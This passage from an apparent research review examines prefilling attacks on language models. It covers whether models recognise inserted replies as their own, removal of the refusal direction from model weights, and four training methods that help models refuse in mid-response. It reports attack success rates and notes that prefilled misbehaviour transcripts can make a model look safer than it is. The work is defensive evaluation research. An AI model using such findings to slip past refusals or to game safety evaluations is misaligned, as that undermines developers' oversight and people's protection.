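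They then replaced what attention could read from the request tokens with the equivalent from a request to describe haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The replacement worked even when they made it only after the answer was finished, so the model must have made the comparison when it reported on the prefill. The reverse change could make the model report a prefill that hadn't happened.

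Haggis is exactly what the substituted request asks for, but it is also a good answer to the original request, and the model still flagged it. The model must therefore have had some expectation about which food it would choose, rather than only checking whether the answer fitted the request. G. and Lindsey found that chat models usually settle on a topic before writing their first word, while base models spread their choices more widely.

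A model could detect a harmful prefill in the same way. Its hidden states at the end of a harmful request already indicate whether it is likely to refuse, and it could compare that plan with the compliant reply. The Qwen results are evidence against this explanation for the Qwen models, which claimed a paragraph on photosynthesis as their own even though it also differs from a planned refusal.

### Removing the refusal direction

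Nguyen and colleagues tested whether refusal causes the recognition gap by editing the weights of six models to remove the refusal direction. The gap shrank to within 6 points of zero in all six. Across all requests, Qwen3-14B claimed 42.1% of its prefilled replies before the edit and 73.6% after it, while the share of natural replies it claimed fell from 83.9% to 74.1%.

This suggests that models infer that a response isn't theirs from their own tendency to refuse the request. Without that tendency, they have no basis for disowning the response. Qwen's behaviour with harmless prefills fits this explanation, as do the unedited Qwen models' hidden states at the end of the follow-up question. The average size of their projection onto the refusal direction was larger after a prefilled reply than after a natural one, by 22% in Qwen3-8B and 9% in Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.1-8B and the two larger Gemma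 models showed no clear difference.

The removal experiment is harder to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues reran the whole evaluation on the edited models. Those models also refuse less without a prefill, so their natural replies become more like their prefilled ones, which alone could shrink the gap. This can't explain why Qwen3-14B claimed more of its prefilled replies, since removing refusal should, if anything, have made those replies more harmful. A cleaner test would keep the original conversations and use the edited model only to answer the follow-up question.

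A bigger problem comes from a control in which Nguyen and colleagues repeated the edit with ten random directions per model. The table shows the gap in percentage points across all requests.

| Model | Unedited | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
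| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing a random direction closed at least 60% of the gap in four of the five models. It closed the whole gap in Qwen3-14B, although this is one of the models that best fit the refusal explanation in the test with harmless prefills. The refusal direction had a clearly separate effect only in Gemma-3-27B, which disowned harmless text even more often than harmful text.

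Removing a random direction had a surprising effect, because such a direction should carry only a tiny part of the information in a vector with thousands of numbers. All ten random directions left Qwen3-14B with nearly the same gap, between −4.4 and −1.8. This hints at a common cause, perhaps something in the editing procedure. The researchers could check this by putting a model through the procedure without removing anything. The edits didn't damage the models generally, since their scores on a standard knowledge test barely changed.

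Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction can account for the gap but isn't the only thing that mediates it. Given the control, the removal experiment adds little support for the idea that the Qwen models reason "I would refuse this." That idea remains plausible mainly because of how the models treated harmless prefills.

### Training models to give better reports

Nguyen and colleagues also used three methods to train nine of the models to claim their natural replies and reject their prefilled ones. They then tested the models on 584 requests from a dataset not used in training. Every method widened the gap in all six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap rose from 20.7 points to between 63 and 67.

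Most of this improvement came from natural replies. The share of these that Llama-3.1-8B claimed rose from 39.9% to between 71% and 80%, while the share of prefilled replies it claimed fell from 19.2% to between 4% and 16%. The training did not carry over to the question about tampering, where Llama-3.1-8B's gap shrank from 12.7 points to between 0 and 5.3. The models seem to have learned to answer one question without learning to recognise a prefill.

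The training also made most models easier to attack. The largest increase was in Gemma-3-27B, where the share of prefilling attacks that succeeded rose from 39.6% to 68.2% under one training method. The size of the effect depends on which classifier judges the responses. In Qwen3-8B, supervised fine-tuning raised the success rate from 47.6% to 61.6% when measured with a small safety classifier, but only from 61.3% to 67.3% with a larger one. With the larger classifier, the rate rose for every combination of model and method except one, where it fell by 0.9 percentage points.

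The training loss applied only to the answer to the follow-up question, not to the harmful reply. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the damage spreads because a model uses the same weights to read a prefilled reply and to continue one. Training also rewarded the model for disowning a harmful answer after finishing it, but not for stopping earlier.

### Taking harm out of the test

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, removed harm as a clue by asking about trivial preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They wrote 1,527 questions and, for each model, kept those it answered the same way in all seven phrasings. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5, which belongs to the last generation of Claude models that accept prefills.

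They then inserted text arguing for the other choice into a visible reasoning block, the start of the answer, or a complete earlier reply that the user then followed up on. In the main tests, the tested model had written this text itself when instructed to argue for that choice.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. The model detects an insertion if it answers "not me" when asked whether someone inserted any of its text. It resists if its final answer differs from the choice the inserted text supported. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5.

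| Where the text went | Detected | Detected but followed | Not detected but resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The model never answered "not me" when nobody had inserted anything, so its detections were not random. But in 32% to 40% of cases, detection occurred without resistance or resistance without detection. When the text was inserted in its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted it 48.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases it did not detect the insertion. When the text was inserted at the start of its answer, the model mostly followed it, even when it could later identify the text as foreign. Across the eight models tested, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

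Resistance depended mainly on which choice the text supported. For Claude Opus 4.5, the odds of resistance were about 32 times higher when the text opposed the model's usual choice than when it supported it. Much of this difference follows from the definition of resistance, because a model that ignores the text and gives its usual answer counts as resisting only if the text supported a different one. Resistance may therefore reflect only a stable preference for the usual answer.

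Wang and colleagues also tried 331 questions about ethics and AI behaviour, such as whether the model would endorse seeking power. When text was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose to 86.8%, but its detection fell almost to chance. In the 493 replies in which it resisted, the model hardly ever said that the text was not its own. When it objected openly, it called the question a test or described the inserted text as its own mistake. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that models often rejected a harmful reply without saying that anyone else had written it.

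### Style and hidden formatting

Detection depended much more on style. When another model rephrased the inserted text without changing its argument, Claude Opus 4.5's odds of detecting it were nearly five times higher, while its resistance changed little. When the model writing the text had five examples of Claude Opus 4.5's ordinary answers to imitate, detection fell from 34%, 35% and 9% in the three positions to 6%, 0% and 0%.

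Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 explain its judgments, sorted the reasons it gave, and found that some relied on the experiment's format. When it detected prefilled text in its reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned structural oddities, mostly the visible reasoning tag, which it rarely writes in answer to casual questions. When it detected prefilled text at the start of an answer, the most common reason was that the text didn't sound like its own writing.

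Longer transcripts contain more clues of this kind. The testing software used by Wang and colleagues attached hidden tags to GPT-5.2's replies when it reloaded them. The transcript viewer didn't show the tags, but the tested model received them, and Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate on one set of chats by 24 percentage points. Some models were also more likely to attribute a programming transcript to themselves if the solution had worked.

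Detection also depended on how the question was worded. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning under the most favourable conditions Wang and colleagues tried, but fewer than usual when the question didn't mention prefilling. The rates in the table therefore describe one combination of question and inserted text, and aren't a fixed measure of the model's ability.

### What this means for tests that use prefills

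Researchers often prefill text to put a model into a situation it would rarely reach by itself. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent had already started to misbehave, for example by sabotaging research, and checked whether the models carried on. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards, in 88% of cases it said that the earlier messages weren't its own.

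If a model treats the misbehaviour as someone else's, it may behave better than it would after starting to misbehave itself, so the test could make it look safer than it is. But the 88% figure does not reliably measure detection, because there were no comparable transcripts of Claude Opus 4.5's own misbehaviour. The model may have answered "not me" only because the conduct was bad.

A model may detect a prefill without mentioning it. In another experiment, 14 models continued ordinary conversations in which Wang and colleagues had replaced one assistant message. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations, although several could detect the replacement well above chance when asked. A prefill may also affect a model that doesn't report it. G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B became less certain about its next words when a prefill departed from its planned topic.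 They traced part of this effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. The model didn't use this signal when it reported on prefills.

How much it matters whether a model can notice a prefill depends on what the prefill represents. In a test of resistance to prefilling attacks, someone else writes the text, just as in a real attack, so any ability to notice this is part of what the test should measure. That ability becomes a problem when the prefill stands in for something the model might have done by itself.

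Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report detection and resistance separately and make prefills more realistic. Their results suggest imitating the model's own style, including untampered conversations as a control, and checking the raw text the model receives for hidden tags. Measuring detection and resistance separately would also help to explain changes between models. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 may be more willing to continue harmful text, or it may be worse at noticing that the text isn't its own.

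## Training models to act on the harm signal in mid-response

Under a prefilling attack, a model usually still carries information about the harm, but the text already in the reply has more influence on its next word. Developers can't remove that influence without making the model's replies incoherent, but they could train the model to stop and refuse whenever the reply is harmful, however long it already is.

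The timing of the reward during training matters. When Nguyen and colleagues rewarded models for disowning a harmful reply after finishing it, most of the models became easier to attack. The four methods below act on the reply while the model is still writing it.

A trained model that gives fewer harmful answers may have started to use its harm signal, or it may have learned an output habit, such as writing "I cannot" after text that resembles the training examples. Such a habit could fail on unfamiliar prefills. Researchers could test for this by erasing the harm direction from the trained model's activations at the response tokens. If the model relies on that signal to recover, it should recover less often, and erasing random directions should have little effect. None of the four studies reports this test, so the evidence that trained models use the harm signal is indirect.

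### Refusals that begin after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r that starts immediately afterwards, even in the middle of a sentence. The loss is

L = α × E[−ln π(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) × E[−ln π(y′ | x′)]

The first term rewards the model for refusing after the first k tokens of a harmful response. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. In the second term, x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the original model's answer to it, so this term discourages changes to ordinary behaviour. The weight α is 0.2.

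These examples teach the model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, which ordinary safety training does not. A refusal is very unlikely at that point, so its first word produces a large gradient. Varying k spreads these large gradients over 100 positions.

A small training run of ten passes over 256 harmful requests reduced harmful answers after a 40-token prefill from 57.0% to 4.5%. Qi and colleagues also varied the maximum length of the harmful openings used in training. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after prefills of different lengths.

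| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 160 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 tokens | 3.0 | 30.6 | 41.8 | 40.0 |
| 25 tokens | 0.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| 50 tokens | 1.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 14.8 |
| 100 tokens | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

Training on openings of up to 5 tokens gave little protection against longer prefills. If training had connected refusal to a harm signal that is equally usable at every depth, the protection should have carried over. This suggests that the model learned to refuse only near the start of a response. But five tokens also contain very little harmful content, so the model had little chance to learn what a harmful answer looks like. Researchers could separate these explanations by placing a harmless passage before the harmful text, which would change the text's position but not its content.

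Training on openings of up to 100 tokens also worked well for openings of 160 tokens, but less well for much longer ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B a harmful prefill of 500 tokens, it refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. That is far better than the ordinary model, but well short of the near-perfect detection by a probe at an inserted header.

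The trained model must use some cue to decide when to stop, because the harmless examples teach it to continue ordinary answers at every depth. The cue is probably not just one model's writing style, because a jailbroken Llama-2 wrote the harmful text for training and a jailbroken GPT-3.5 wrote the test prefills. But every harmful opening in training follows a harmful request, so the model could have learned to react to the request, the reply or both. Testing it on mismatched pairs, such as a harmless request followed by a harmful opening, would distinguish these possibilities.

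Qi and colleagues also found larger differences between the trained model's predictions and the base model's at later tokens. Neither this finding nor the attack results show what the hidden states contribute.

The training only slightly reduced the model's performance in ordinary use. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with those of an older reference model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on knowledge, maths and coding tests barely changed. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemma refused 12.8% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions after recovery training, compared with 14.0% before. But the model wrote its own opening in these tests, so they don't show whether it would abandon a legitimate answer that a developer had prefilled.

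### Training on the hardest cases

Recovery training chooses k at random, so it may spend much of its effort on cases the model already handles. Lyu and colleagues instead train on the partial replies from which the model is least likely to recover. They give each candidate partial reply s a margin:

M(s) = H(s) − R(s)

H(s) is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful answer. R(s) is the average log-probability per token of a refusal opening, taking the most probable of four stock phrases. If continuing averages −1 and refusing averages −4, the margin is 3. If they average −2 and −2.5, it is 0.5, and training would use the partial reply with the margin of 3. Writing s* for the candidate with the largest margin, the full objective is to minimise

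L = λ × E[−ln p(r | x, s*)] + (1 − λ) × E[−ln p(y′ | x′)]

with λ set to 0.5. The current model computes the margins, so as it gets better at recovering from one kind of partial reply, training moves on to others.

Lyu and colleagues compared this method with fine-tuning on plain refusals and with recovery examples that always contained 50 harmful tokens. They tested each version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with ordinary prefills and with refusals interrupted by harmful text. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded at each length of harmful text.

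| Test | Training | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Plain refusals | 75.3 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Prefill | Recovery examples | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Prefill | Hardest cases | 6.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| Interrupted refusal | Plain refusals | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Interrupted refusal | Recovery examples | 18.4 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 34.3 |
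| Interrupted refusal | Hardest cases | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

Training on the hardest cases protected against prefills no better than ordinary recovery training. Both methods failed about one time in five when the prefill was 100 tokens long, only twice the length used in training. Of two newer models tested with 100-token prefills, Llama 3.1 8B failed less often after hardest-case training than after recovery training (23.1% against 29.0%), but Gemma-2-9B failed more often (29.2% against 22.6%).

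The method's clear advantage is on interrupted refusals, where recovery training does noticeably worse than on prefills. If a model had learned to respond to harm in the reply, an earlier refusal shouldn't make it do worse and, if anything, should make it easier to return to refusing. Some of what recovery training teaches therefore seems to depend on the form of its examples, although it still cut the success rate of 25-token interruptions from 76.6% to 18.4%.

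Hardest-case training might instead teach the model to go back to a refusal that is already in the text. That habit can't explain the training's results on ordinary prefills, which contain no earlier refusal.

Lyu and colleagues again scored replies by checking for stock refusal phrases, and they report no results for harmless requests or general ability, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model refusing too readily. Measuring the refusal score R(s) could help us tell. If the model responds to harm, R(s) should rise after harmful text but stay low after equally abrupt harmless text. If that rise depends on the harm signal, erasing the harm direction should bring R(s) back down.

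### Changing the order of the training data

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, try to improve protection without using any recovery examples. Their method, Staged-Competence, uses direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, presented roughly from easy to hard. Before training, the model answers each prompt, and a separate program turns the answer and the two responses into vectors that represent their meaning. A pair is easy if the model's answer is closer to the safe response:

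margin = cos(answer, safe response) − cos(answer, unsafe response)

The researchers divide the sorted pairs into three stages. Within each stage, the model trains on the easiest pairs first, and the number of pairs available grows roughly with the square root of the time elapsed. A quarter of the way through a stage, half of its pairs are available.

DPO scores changes in probability relative to a reference model, normally a copy from before training. Its training signal weakens as the model comes to favour the safe response more than the reference does. Staged-Competence resets this comparison by replacing the reference with the current model at the start of every stage, so the later positions may receive useful gradients for longer.

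To measure how deep the effect goes, Kumar and colleagues use per-token suppression, the fall in the log-probability of each token of an unsafe response:

δ(t) = ln π_before(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln π_after(y_t | x, y_<t)

Averaged over 200 unsafe responses and three models, the log-probability of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 fell by 3.3 nats after standard DPO and by 9.0 after Staged-Competence. This means standard DPO made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than it was before training, while Staged-Competence made it about 8,100 times less likely.

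Total suppression over all the measured positions roughly tripled, while suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose 2.7 times. The later positions' share of the total therefore appears not to have grown, so this large increase doesn't show that the protection reaches further into the response relative to its strength near the start. Staged-Competence seems to have the same effect as standard DPO, but stronger at all positions.

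Suppression also doesn't show whether the lost probability goes to a refusal, a different harmful wording or incoherent text. The safest interpretation is that the model has become much less likely to reproduce these particular responses. Measuring the probability that a refusal starts at the same positions would show whether the model has become more likely to recover.

The prefill results suggest that the model has learned to act on the harm signal mid-response, at least near the start. The tests used 20-token prefills from known harmful answers, and a judge model assessed the whole response, including the prefill. This may have inflated the attack success rates, since even a reply that turns into a refusal contains some harmful text.

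| Model | Attack success, before training | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence | Change in MMLU score from standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% | −2.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% | −0.9 points |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% | −3.0 points |

The method improved substantially on standard DPO in every model, and part of the improvement remained when the researchers used only the gradual expansion of the pool or only the staged reference updates. But they didn't test longer prefills, so they have no attack results for most of the positions where they measured suppression. Scores fell slightly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and Llama-3-8B lost 3.2 points on a common-sense test. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions stayed below 2%.

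All three models had already had their refusal behaviour removed. Llorente-Saguer found that such models still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so they are a good place to look for a new connection between harm and refusal. But Kumar and colleagues didn't examine the hidden states. A probe could show whether suppression is stronger when the harm signal is stronger, and erasing the harm direction could show whether suppression depends on that direction.

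They also trained the ordinary chat versions of these models, but report results only for direct requests, nearly all of which the models already refused. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) tests further safety training on an ordinary chat model with prefilled responses. The training lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 6.74% to 1.86%, so even a model that already resists most of these prefills can improve somewhat.

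Reading the recovered responses gives a little more information about how a model avoids harm. Bach and colleagues tested their own training method on Qwen3-8B with 384 AdvBench requests, and the number of safe responses with explicit reasoning about safety rose from 9 to 196. The attack still succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% to 73.4% for other methods of preserving safety. Explicit reasoning is more informative than a stock refusal, but a model can also learn to write it out of habit.

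### Training the harm and refusal directions together

HARC, the method developed by Chua and colleagues, is the only one of the four whose loss refers to the hidden states. It is meant to make harm and refusal rise together, so that an attack can't suppress one and leave the other unused. Let a be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and b the similarity between the state at the last template token and the refusal direction. The losses for harmful and harmless requests are:

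L_harmful = max(0, 0.5 − a) + max(0, 0.5 − b)

L_harmless = max(0, a) + max(0, b)

A matching pair of losses applies to the response. They use the average state over its first 32 tokens and the response versions of the two directions. Another term trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and a final one penalises changes to its predictions on harmless requests. Chua and colleagues recompute the directions every 200 steps because training gradually shifts them.

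The loss links the harm and refusal directions less directly than its purpose suggests. It trains the two signals to appear on the same inputs, but doesn't require the refusal signal to depend on the harm signal. For example, if a harmful request has a refusal similarity of 0.2, the refusal term is 0.3 whether the harm similarity is 0.6 or −0.6. The model can therefore reduce this term by raising its refusal signal on harmful requests, regardless of its harm signal.

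A model can also raise both response scores just by refusing, because in the original models refusals lie further along the response harm direction than harmful answers do. Chua and colleagues list refusals as the training responses to harmful requests. If the response loss uses those refusals, it never trains the model to break off a harmful answer that has already begun.

After training, the harm and refusal directions at the end of the request were more closely aligned, and successful DAN and PAIR attacks produced states more like those of plain harmful requests. These results are evidence of an internal change, and the other three studies don't provide such evidence. But we would expect closer alignment from any training that makes harmful requests produce a stronger refusal state, so the closer alignment doesn't show that the model now refuses because it registers harm.

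HARC was effective against four jailbreaks that rewrite or disguise the request. The harm score in the table is the judge's average rating of the responses, rescaled so that 0 is a clear refusal and 1 is full compliance.

| Model and training | Harm score, four attacks | Harm score, CodeAttack only | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.430 | 0.350 | 10.9% |
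| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 0.455 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.632 | 0.417 | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal fine-tuning | 0.257 | 0.505 | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 0.133 | 0.340 | 2.6% |

HARC reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, which is unusual, and left average general ability almost unchanged. Much of the reduction in unnecessary refusals comes from the penalty on harmless predictions. In Llama, adding only that penalty to ordinary refusal training lowered refusals of XSTest questions from 23.9% to 6.5%.

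Training on the directions added protection. On three of the attacks, Llama's average harm score was 0.233 with only refusal training and the penalty. It fell to 0.120 with the request losses added, 0.113 with the response losses added, and 0.120 with both. In Qwen, the request losses alone gave 0.147, slightly better than the 0.173 with both. Training on response states therefore did not consistently make the models more robust than training on the request alone.

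HARC helped least against CodeAttack, which hides the request in code. After training, the model's internal states on CodeAttack prompts remained close to those for harmless requests, and Chua and colleagues explain that HARC can only strengthen a harm signal that already exists. The weak result fits a defence that depends on the signal, but also a refusal habit that doesn't transfer to code. Qi and colleagues saw a similar weakness after recovery training, which reduced CodeAttack's success rate on Llama-2 only from 82.5% to 53.5%.

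Unnecessary refusals increased more in some larger models. On CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal, the rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen2.5 72B and from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama 3.1 70B. Fine-tuning on only about 160 harmful examples also undid HARC in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, returning the model to its original behaviour. Recovery training was somewhat more resistant in Llama-2, where fine-tuning on 100 such examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% without it.

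Chua and colleagues report no tests of HARC against prefilling attacks, so we don't know whether it works when someone else has written the start of the reply. Its response loss averages over only 32 tokens, so we also have no particular reason to expect protection at the 500th token.

Repeating one of Kwon's experiments on a model trained with HARC would be a good test of whether the training makes the response-harm signal cause refusal. In Qwen2.5-1.5B without HARC training, adding the harm direction only to tokens the model had generated after a prefill restored refusal at most 3% of the time. If HARC has this effect, adding the response-harm direction at the same tokens should restore refusal much more often after training, and adding random directions should not. Erasing the response-harm direction should make the trained model continue the harmful answer more often. The test would need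 to be run at several depths, with harmless prefills as a control, because a model that had only become quicker to refuse would also abandon those.
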